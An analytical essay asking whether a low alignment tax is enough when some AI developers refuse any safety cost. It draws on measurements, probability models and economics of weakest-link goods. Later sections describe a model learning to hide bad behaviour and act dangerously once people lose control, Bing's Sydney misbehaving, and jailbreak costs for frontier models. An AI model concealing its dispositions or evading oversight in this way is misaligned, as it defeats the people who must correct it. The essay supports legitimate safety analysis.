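# Whether a low alignment tax is enough when some AI developers will not pay any safety cost

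## What the alignment tax is and what it means for it to be low

The alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned system of the same kind. An unaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and credits Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, with popularizing the term.

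Much technical research on AI safety is meant to make this tax small. The reasoning is mostly commercial: a developer who spends heavily on safety falls behind one who doesn't, so developers will only adopt cheap safety methods. People who accept that reasoning still disagree about whether a small tax would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Intent alignment

"Aligned" has several meanings in this literature. The meaning relevant to the tax comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with Filan (2021), and the name remains in use.

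Christiano's definition of alignment concerns a system's motive and leaves out its skill. He compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples for a boss who actually prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the boss wanted. An aligned system can likewise misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned system by accident. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what counts as a motive in a machine.

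Intent alignment does not require the operator to mean well, so a system that does its best to help a poisoner is intent-aligned with the poisoner.

Christiano explained the danger of unaligned AI to Filan by describing a future in which machines do nearly all the important thinking. An unaligned system would then be like a bad employee, but there might be ten such employees for every human, and by default they would be running most of the militaries that matter. Christiano guessed that alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already accounts for the chance that alignment goes fine.

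### Paying the tax and reducing it

A reference entry on the forum LessWrong includes money, developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance in the alignment tax. It describes two extremes. If aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned version. If aligning it destroys all performance, alignment is useless in practice, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The entry places the likely tax between these extremes.

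Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), a talk at an effective altruism conference, is the usual source on how to deal with the tax. Christiano had posted the slides the year before, in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The talk divides the goal of making AI go well into three jobs: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. The tax belongs to the alignment job. Rohin Shah, who summarised the talk for the Alignment Newsletter, describes the tax as the cost of insisting on deploying only aligned AI.

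One way to deal with the alignment tax is to help developers pay it, either by persuading important actors to care about alignment or by drawing up agreements that make it easier for them to pay it together. Shah's example of such an agreement is the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles. The other way is to reduce the tax through technical research. Researchers can make easily aligned algorithms more capable, or make the algorithms that everyone uses easier to align. Christiano works on the latter. He hopes to find a general way to transform a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward), so that every later improvement to an algorithm carries over to its aligned version.

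Roughly, a developer deploys the aligned system when the tax, T, is less than the most that developer is willing to accept, W. Technical research lowers T, while persuasion, agreements and regulation raise W. Progress on either makes the other job easier. For example, a treaty that no one would sign at a tax of 50% might be feasible at 2%. In a comment under *AI alignment landscape*, Shah similarly divides policy work into work that improves our ability to pay such technical taxes and work that helps society handle AI's effects, and notes that better coordination often serves both. Both T and W vary between developers, which is easy to forget when people speak of the alignment tax as a single number.

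The alignment tax can change as AI improves, so a low tax on today's systems is weak evidence of a low tax on much stronger ones. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) proposes treating the tax as a function of how capable the technology is. This function can describe both "solving" alignment, after which the spending can stop, and paying a constant share for safety forever, two ideas that otherwise seem to conflict.

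### Three ways of counting the cost

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, separated three components of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the baseline. If the aligned model can do this only by writing two answers to every request and keeping the better one, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.

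A *development tax* is the expense of doing alignment work, including researchers, computing power and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guesses that the tax for InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions, was 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that expense doesn't depend on the size of the model.

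A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment work adds before a model can be deployed. OpenAI took about nine months to get from the raw GPT-3 to a sufficiently aligned model. Leike thought a comparable job would take three months with the tools and data already in place. That saving lasts only as long as the same techniques keep working, and Leike expected them to fail once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

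*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a parallel distinction between performance, cost and date, which matters because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. InstructGPT took months of work and a noticeable share of the budget, and it lost some ground on standard tests of question answering and translation. Yet on prompts of the kind OpenAI's customers wrote, human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. The performance tax was negative for those customers because it was hard to get any help from an unaligned language model of that era.

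How low the alignment tax needs to be depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he granted that the products differed in other ways. For a system that does alignment research inside a laboratory, which has no customers to lose, he could imagine accepting a tax of ten or even a hundred times. If the research would otherwise use computing power worth 1% of a new model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

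### Recent measurements

Researchers who measure the tax today mostly look at performance. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax simply as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before to after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured that drop in s1.1-32B, an openly available model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful requests with suitable replies, using two sets. In DirectRefusal, the model thinks briefly in fixed wording and then refuses, while in SafeChain it reasons at length before replying. They tested reasoning with mathematics and science questions, and safety with 1,000 harmful prompts. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later ran a similar experiment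 on the smaller s1.1-7B. They suspected that much of the drop came from training a model on text unlike its own, so they had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them.

| Study and model | Safety training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| | SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| | DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
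| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | None | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| | DirectRefusal, restated by the model | 48.7% | 1.9% |

The training behind the first study's results took ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips. The development tax was therefore close to nothing, while DirectRefusal's performance tax was about half the model's reasoning accuracy, roughly the reverse of InstructGPT. Losing performance didn't always make a model safer, either. Another model in the same study, LIMO32B, lost eight points on a graduate-level science test after SafeChain training and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

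Restating the examples cut the loss from 39 points to 9 with little reduction in safety. With STAR-1, another set of safety examples, restating them recovered only 3.4 points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that methods for reducing the tax work but leave a slight loss.

An average can also hide which abilities get worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives scores for the model Qwen2.5-7B at a weak and a strong setting of alignment. The stronger setting lowered scores by about 2 points on a broad knowledge test and 17 on school mathematics, but raised the truthfulness score by almost 5.

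These models are small, and in the two studies in the table, alignment mainly means refusing harmful requests. Counting refusals is easier than measuring whether a system is trying to do what its developers want. The figures therefore suggest that the tax depends heavily on the method, but they are weaker evidence of how large the tax would be for intent alignment in the most capable systems.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

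So far we have assumed that the tax applies to everything a system does. Gooen (2026) drops that assumption in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. Perhaps fewer than 1% of tasks carry any risk of catastrophe, and a developer could use expensive safeguards only for those. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by 100 and applies to one action in a thousand, total cost rises by about 10%.

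The extra money could pay for more checking while the system runs, or for separate models that developers have vetted more thoroughly or built to be easier to inspect. To find the dangerous tasks, Gooen would start with obvious candidates, such as developing frontier AI models. Companies could also route dangerous steps through a few controlled points, much as a firm lets only a few trusted employees access the bank account and makes everyone else file a request.

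The total cost depends heavily on how rare the dangerous tasks are. At one action in a hundred, the same safeguard roughly doubles it, and even the favourable case adds 10%, the level Leike feared might be too high for a competitive market. (Gooen might reply that customers already pay more for reliability where the stakes are high.) Gooen worries most that risk may be spread across so many tasks that no one can isolate it, although he doesn't expect this. If he is right that it won't be, very expensive safety methods become worth developing, because a tax of 100 times on the right actions could still count as low overall, though developers would still have to choose to apply them.

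### Enough for what?

Suppose research lowers the alignment tax to 1%, and nine of the ten developers that can build the most capable systems accept it.

If the alignment tax is low enough for most developers to accept, most AI systems in use will be aligned, and for some dangers that may be nearly all that matters. In the future Christiano described to Filan, the danger comes from the number of unaligned systems, which do most of the world's work until people can no longer take it back. A low tax directly addresses that danger by making most systems aligned.

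A stricter standard requires every frontier developer's systems to be aligned, so the tenth developer is a failure, however small its market share. Meeting the standard depends on the *least* willing developer's W, and a tax low enough for the other nine may still be too high for that one.

A different, and perhaps even more demanding, condition is that no unaligned system causes a catastrophe. If nine of ten developers pay the alignment tax, their aligned systems might be strong enough to keep the tenth's from doing lasting harm. But even if all ten pay, an eleventh developer who was far from the frontier when they chose to do so might build an unaligned system that causes a catastrophe a few years later. The outcome depends not only on the size of the tax but also on how much damage one unaligned system can do, who can build one, and what everyone else can do about it.

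The dispute over whether a low alignment tax is enough is about catastrophe in this sense. Someone can accept that a low tax would lead nearly every developer to adopt alignment and still think that a single refusal would cause a catastrophe.

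## The argument that one developer who refuses is enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, holds roughly this view. In 2022 he wrote that the situation would look "pretty nerve-wracking" even if a safe, powerful system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many players might build systems without the extra effort. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

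The argument has four premises:

1. Several developers will be able to build a dangerous AI system.
2. At least one of them will be a holdout, a developer who deploys such a system without paying the alignment tax, however small the tax is.
3. One unaligned system can cause a catastrophe that nobody else is able to stop.
4. Nothing will prevent the holdout from deploying.

If all four premises are true, a catastrophe is still quite possible even with a low alignment tax. The size of the tax affects only the premise about holdouts, so research that lowers it helps only if developers who would have refused the tax accept it instead. The argument also assumes that a developer who refuses the tax ends up with an unaligned system. If systems were aligned by default, there would be no alignment tax.

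### Why expect a holdout

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do the same. He argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so ever weaker actors can build a dangerous system. In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment, Yudkowsky thought that, at best, such systems would take three months to two years to spread beyond a very few actors.

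AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the risks of AI, points to GPT-3 as a precedent. About a year after OpenAI announced it, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within another six months roughly six developers had done so. This is decent evidence that several developers will follow a leader, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's timing, because matching a model's size is easier than matching its abilities. He also doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure of five.

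Yudkowsky thinks that if the strongest developers all hold back, they only delay the day when a weaker one goes ahead. Building a system too weak to do damage doesn't help either, because it won't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first developers would have to use their AI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger defends the premise about holdouts in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He writes that if fifty large AI companies picked at random could use dangerous AI, at least one would. He calls this a "weak" claim, meaning that it doesn't take much to make it true. The arithmetic supports him if the companies decide independently. A 1.4% chance that any given company goes ahead gives even odds that at least one does, and a 4.5% chance makes it 90% likely.

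Bensinger was answering critics who thought he had neglected society's response. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, counts regulation, race dynamics and decisions about open-sourcing as part of that response, and suspects the whole case is more sociology than computer science. Stefan Schubert, another critic, argues that if doom depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will respond, nobody should be close to certain of doom. Bensinger agrees that this uncertainty is one of the biggest reasons for hope. But he thinks even a panicked ban would only delay the problem by perhaps five years, or twenty if things went amazingly well.

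I think the critics have a point that Bensinger's example obscures. The claim that fifty companies will someday have a dangerous ability is much stronger than a claim about what they would do with it, and it describes the outcome that governments are best placed to prevent.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more cautious version of the argument. As more actors become able to build dangerous systems, their beliefs, values and incentives will vary more, and some plausibly won't be careful enough even if many are. But Carlsmith stresses that developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market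 pressure keep standards up.

These examples suggest that outside pressure can get most firms in an industry to pay for safety. They are less reassuring about a single firm that still refuses, because aviation and medicine can survive a rare failure and learn from it, while the argument concerns a failure that nobody can stop.

### A simple model

A small model shows how much of the danger a low tax might remove. Its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the premises interact rather than estimate the actual risk.

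Suppose that N developers can each build a dangerous system. Each deploys one unsafely with probability r, and each unsafe deployment causes a catastrophe with probability d. Any given developer then causes a catastrophe with probability rd and avoids one with probability 1 − rd. If the developers act independently, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − rd)^N, so the probability of a catastrophe is

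P = 1 − (1 − rd)^N

The chance of an unsafe deployment has two parts:

r = m + s(t)

Here t is the alignment tax, assumed for simplicity to be the same for every developer, and s(t) is the chance that a developer skips safety because of its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns of this commercial pressure. As the tax falls to zero, so does s(t). The remaining part, m, is the chance that a developer deploys unsafely for reasons other than cost, such as overconfidence or malice, and it does not change with the tax.

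| Case | N | r | d | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial tax | 20 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 71% |
| No tax | 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 18% |
| No tax, many more developers | 200 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 87% |
| No tax, few developers | 3 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3% |
| No tax, strong defences | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2% |
| No tax, rarer holdouts | 20 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5% |

Removing the tax cuts the risk from 71% to 18%, a huge improvement, but 18% is still a terrible risk. With 200 developers and no tax, the risk is higher than with twenty developers and a substantial tax.

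The last three rows correspond to the main replies to the argument. Control of computing power lowers N, aligned systems that protect everyone else lower d, and m falls if safe practice spreads even to reluctant developers. The table can't show which reply is best, because the reductions differ in size (almost sevenfold for N, tenfold for d and fourfold for m) and are invented, like the other numbers in the table.

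When the risk is small, P is close to the product of N, m and d, so halving any one of them has about the same effect. Reducing P from 18% to 1% requires cutting the product roughly twentyfold. One measure alone might not achieve that, but cutting all three inputs by a factor of 2.7 would. Someone can therefore doubt that compute controls, defences or the spread of safe practice would work alone and still be fairly optimistic about combining them.

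### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, developers decide independently, but real developers read the same research and face overlapping laws, and Carlsmith notes that the safety of their systems can be correlated even if they never coordinate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the industry has a reckless culture, in which case each developer deploys unsafely with probability 10%, and otherwise nobody does. Each developer's overall chance of deploying unsafely is still 2%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one deploys unsafely is 13%, instead of 18% if they decide independently. With 100 developers, it is 20% instead of 87%, because no developer deploys unsafely when the culture is good, however many there are.

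The same applies to d. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of all unsafe deployments get past society's defences. It could also mean that the defences will stop either every unsafe system or none, and that we consider the two equally likely. On the second reading, 200 developers give a risk of 49%. Schubert's objection is partly correct, because a large N doesn't make catastrophe nearly certain if we are unsure about something that affects every developer at once.

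Developers also react to one another, which can raise r. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Each lab generally races harder when there are more of them, and a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or speed limit.

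If Gan is right, s depends on N as well as on the tax, so an extra developer adds another chance of disaster and also makes the others less careful. But delay is part of the alignment tax, so the pressure to be less careful should ease if careful development takes hardly any longer. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But that openness would also help outsiders build dangerous systems, which would raise N.

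Treating all developers as identical hides how the risk is distributed among them, and the remedy depends on that distribution. Suppose nineteen out of twenty would never deploy unsafely and the twentieth would do so with probability 40%. The average is again 2%, and P barely changes, at 20%. But stopping the reckless developer would now eliminate the risk, whereas removing ten of the careful ones would not reduce it.

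A reckless developer may also move faster than the others. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always ignores safety, and that team wins the race. A low tax weakens this effect, since skipping safety saves little time. A holdout might equally be well behind the leaders. The leaders could then resist its system more easily, so d would be lower for the holdout than for a careless leader.

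The model covers a single period in which each developer makes one choice. If twenty developers face the same choice every year for ten years, there are 200 choices, and the risk is 87%. Even a small annual risk eventually becomes a large one if it stays constant. But if m or d halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 33%, however many years pass. AI Safety Fundamentals expects something like this once safe methods catch up with dangerous capabilities, because people will have less reason to deploy unsafe AI and safe AI may make society more resilient.

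Finally, each unsafe deployment in the model either causes a full catastrophe or does no harm. Carlsmith, like Christiano, thinks many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single one would. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if at least three of the twenty developers deploy unsafely. At r = 0.12 the risk is then 44%, and removing the tax lowers it to 0.7%. The case against relying on a low tax therefore needs the premise that one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is more controversial than the claim that some developer will refuse to pay the tax.

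### Weakest-link public goods

Economists have studied a similar problem since *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good. Under the usual rule, the amount is the sum of all contributions. Under a weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it is the largest.

Hirshleifer's example is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Disease eradication has the same structure. It fails if even one country doesn't eliminate the disease, as *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* notes.

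Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. An islander who builds too low a dyke gets flooded along with everyone else, however high the neighbours' dykes are. This is a reason not to assume that developers will free-ride on each other's safety work, at least if they understand the danger and care about it to a similar degree.

When a system depends on its weakest link, people who care much less than the others make it less reliable. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers people who each value a working system at v and whose effort costs them c per unit. The person with the lowest ratio of v to c determines how reliable the system is, so adding identical people makes no difference. If people's costs vary, though, a larger group is likely to include someone with a lower ratio, which makes the system less reliable.

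Varian was writing about computer systems, but his ratio helps explain which developers a low alignment tax can persuade. Lowering the tax lowers c, and as c approaches zero the ratio becomes very large for anyone who places some positive value on safety, so even a rather indifferent developer eventually finds safety work worthwhile. The developers it can't persuade, who make up m, are those for whom v is zero or negative and those who wrongly believe that extra effort would make no difference.

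Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* challenges the island example. A careful owner can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. If two people share a square island, the careful one can build along three sides instead of two and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This is wasteful compared with cooperation, since the two owners may build five sides' worth of dyke when a shared one needs only four. The equivalent for AI would be a defence that protects people without the holdout's cooperation. If such a defence is affordable, AI safety isn't a weakest-link good.

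### The unilateralist's curse

The problem of holdouts can arise even if no developer is selfish or malicious, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider N agents who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, and each agent mistakes it for beneficial with probability p, the chance that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

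This is the earlier formula with p in place of rd. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. Four agents are then enough for roughly even odds that someone acts. The outcome depends on the most optimistic agent, even though the agents' estimates are accurate on average. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Austin thought that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

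*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may suffer from the same curse, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome. Here the relevant action is deploying without paying the alignment tax. A low tax reduces the gain from doing so, which means a developer must underestimate the danger by more before it looks worthwhile. If a low tax moved the true value from −1 to −2 in the example above, p would fall from 16% to about 2%. But a developer convinced that its system is already safe has no reason to pay even a 1% tax. Part of m can therefore come from honest mistakes, which better evidence about danger might correct but a lower tax would not.

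Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. In one version of their model, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates the value to be above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. Agents can also agree to follow a vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year. These remedies depend on people being willing to defer to the group, so they would do little to stop a developer who is prepared to endanger others to gain power.

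### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the worry to technology in general. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but among enough people a few would, and they would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

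In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely. Many act mostly out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. This supports the premise that nothing prevents the holdout from deploying. The world generally lacks the policing and global governance needed to stop it, and an agreement among today's leading AI companies wouldn't supply them.

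Bostrom also explains that the more damage each capable actor can do, the fewer of them it takes to endanger civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. In the model, a higher d makes the same N and m much more dangerous.

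He distinguishes this vulnerability, in which destruction becomes easy enough for people with rare motives to carry out, from one in which powerful actors with ordinary motives have an incentive to do something devastating. A high alignment tax creates the second problem because it rewards ordinary companies for skimping on safety. Lowering the tax is a good response to that problem, but it doesn't stop people who want destruction for its own sake.

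Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has yet to see a data series for weapons, germs or computer hacking that shows technology letting small groups do more and more damage, though people often warn of this. He also warns against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely scenarios.

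Even if Bostrom is right that some actors have apocalyptic motives, those motives alone don't make a handful of capable developers very dangerous. He remarks that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it wouldn't be so alarming for a handful of actors to have that ability. As long as only a few companies and governments can build the most dangerous systems, the argument about holdouts needs a more common reason for refusing, such as overconfidence or ambition.

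## Which developers refuse, and whether safe practice spreads to them

Developers refuse the alignment tax for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Why the developer refuses | What a lower tax does | What else might change its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs too much | Helps a lot | Subsidies, liability, legal requirements |
| A rival might get ahead | Helps if alignment also takes little time | Proof that rivals take the same precautions, or a longer lead over them |
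| It doesn't believe in the risk | Helps little | Evidence, accidents, pressure from staff, law |
| It altered or stole someone else's model | Almost nothing | Tighter control over the original model |
| It intends harm | Nothing, or makes matters worse | Denying it the means, deterrence, defence |

A developer can have several of these reasons at once. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In one, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the beliefs and priorities of people who worry about AI but can't slow down, perhaps because it thinks letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. It spends its limited safety budget on whatever removes the most risk for the money, so cheaper alignment methods make its systems safer more or less directly.

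Other developers give these risks little weight and act only when employees, regulators or the public push them. They choose the measures that best satisfy those groups, even if other measures would reduce the risks more. An effective method with a low alignment tax can then go unused because nobody outside the company knows to ask for it.

Evidence should persuade a developer who refuses only because it doesn't believe in the risk. Redwood Research points out that a developer who becomes convinced will even be grateful for the warning. But Redwood expects evidence about misaligned systems to remain confusing enough for developers to dismiss part of it.

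### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

A developer who intends harm may willingly accept the alignment tax to get intent alignment. Someone planning a large cyberattack, for example, wants an AI system that carries out the plan and has no goals of its own. Such a developer ends up with an aligned system, so it isn't strictly a holdout, but it refuses any safeguard that protects other people.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI system is aligned with. Alignment helps a malicious principal by making the system more useful and less likely to cause an accident that hurts them. The risk of such an accident might otherwise have deterred them. One of the paper's examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI aligned with it for mass surveillance.

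Better alignment makes misuse more effective only if the wrongdoer is the AI's principal, meaning the party the AI is aligned with. When a member of the public asks a company's chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the principal is the company, and a chatbot that is better aligned with the company is more likely to refuse. Alignment research can therefore reduce misuse by customers while making misuse by developers more effective.

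Guest and colleagues recommend countering malicious developers by licensing powerful systems, keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and other developers' models, punishing misuse, and making society more resilient to it. They still consider alignment work very valuable overall, which is easier to accept while only a few, mostly commercial, developers can build the most capable systems.

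### The dangerous valley

Well-meaning developers can also do more harm after some alignment work than before it. A company won't release a system so unreliable that it would probably ruin the company. If alignment work makes the system somewhat safer, the company may expect to gain from releasing it even though everyone else can still expect to lose. Guest and colleagues call the range of safety levels where this happens the dangerous valley.

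Let p be the probability that releasing a system causes a catastrophe. If the developer gains b from the release and loses l in a catastrophe, releasing pays when

p < b / l

The same rule applies to society, with gain B and loss L, so a release should happen only when p < B / L. Because most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, B / L is usually far smaller than b / l. The valley is the range of p between B / L and b / l.

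Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and could lose at most its entire value, $200 billion, in a catastrophe. It will release the system if the probability of catastrophe, p, is below 5%. If society would gain $50 billion from the release and lose $50 trillion in a catastrophe, the system should be released only if p is below 0.1%. Alignment work that cuts p from 20% to 2% would therefore lead the company to release a system it would otherwise have kept back, at an expected cost to society of $1 trillion.

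Further work could bring p down to 0.05%, at which point the release would be good for everyone. That would save society an expected $975 billion but the company only $3.9 billion, so the company won't spend more than $3.9 billion on it. A low alignment tax is therefore enough if it covers full alignment, because the company will then do the work unprompted. If only partial alignment is cheap, the company will stop before the release is good for everyone.

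A developer can also enter the valley by mistake if it overestimates how well its methods worked. For developers that enter knowingly, Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release when the risk to society is too high.

### How far self-interest goes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that self-interest would lead developers to do much of the work of aligning their systems. He thought alignment might be the hardest part of deploying a superhuman AI system. He argued that no company could use a model across the economy unless it could keep the model from breaking the law. He also thought society would not allow anyone to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as a drug regulator would not approve a medicine with that risk.

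Aschenbrenner compared the public response to AI to the start of the covid pandemic. In February 2020 he and others despaired that nobody was paying attention, and a few weeks later America locked down. He expected the response to AI to be clumsy too, but intense enough that a developer without a convincing alignment method would struggle to deploy. Even if the chance of that were only 50%, alignment would be worth a great deal of money, so a developer who cares only about winning the race should still invest heavily in it.

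In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The order supports Aschenbrenner's prediction about how strongly society would react. It gives less support to his conclusion about incentives, because the department cited national security and targeted the company with the highest safety score in the index. If governments restrict models for being powerful, however well aligned they are, developers gain less by aligning them.

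His argument also depends on the developer needing customers or official permission. A holdout that runs a dangerous system inside its own data centre, or a government that builds one for its army, may need neither.

Karnofsky thinks that making an AI system safe enough to sell could take much less effort, and a different kind of effort, than making it robustly safe. When a developer trains away bad behaviour it has noticed, the system may learn to hide what it would do and to act dangerously only when people could no longer stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it's hard to tell from someone's behaviour now how they will treat you once they have power over you.

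Customers only see how an AI system behaves while people are still in control, so a product that behaves well then will sell even if it would behave badly once people lost control. Ruling out that danger might require using AI systems to check one another or examining a model's internal workings, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a developer has done either. Similarly, commercial pressure gives a company reason to keep ordinary hackers out, but it won't by itself make the company able to resist a state that wants to steal its models.

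In effect there are two alignment taxes, one for making a system aligned enough to sell and another for keeping it safe when it could do serious harm. Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to expect nearly everyone to pay the first. If the second is much higher, companies may believe they have paid it when they have paid only the first.

Fixing a commercial product's behavior may even remove useful warnings. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so strangely that it made alignment problems widely known. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with existing methods. They also think it may have been good for the world that it didn't, because those methods might not work on more capable systems and a well-behaved chatbot would have given people a false sense of security.

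### Published methods, recruits and customers

Safe practice can also spread from one developer to another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes several ways this happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt a safety method once someone publishes it. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

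Amodei has an obvious interest in this theory, because it justifies building powerful AI to make AI safer. He acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence on others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism depends on developers competing for the same staff and caring about their reputation. It probably works well between neighbouring companies in San Francisco and poorly on a secret military project.

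A test from July 2026 suggests that publishing and demonstrating a method isn't enough to get even all leading companies to adopt it. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to make four frontier models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already run in their products.

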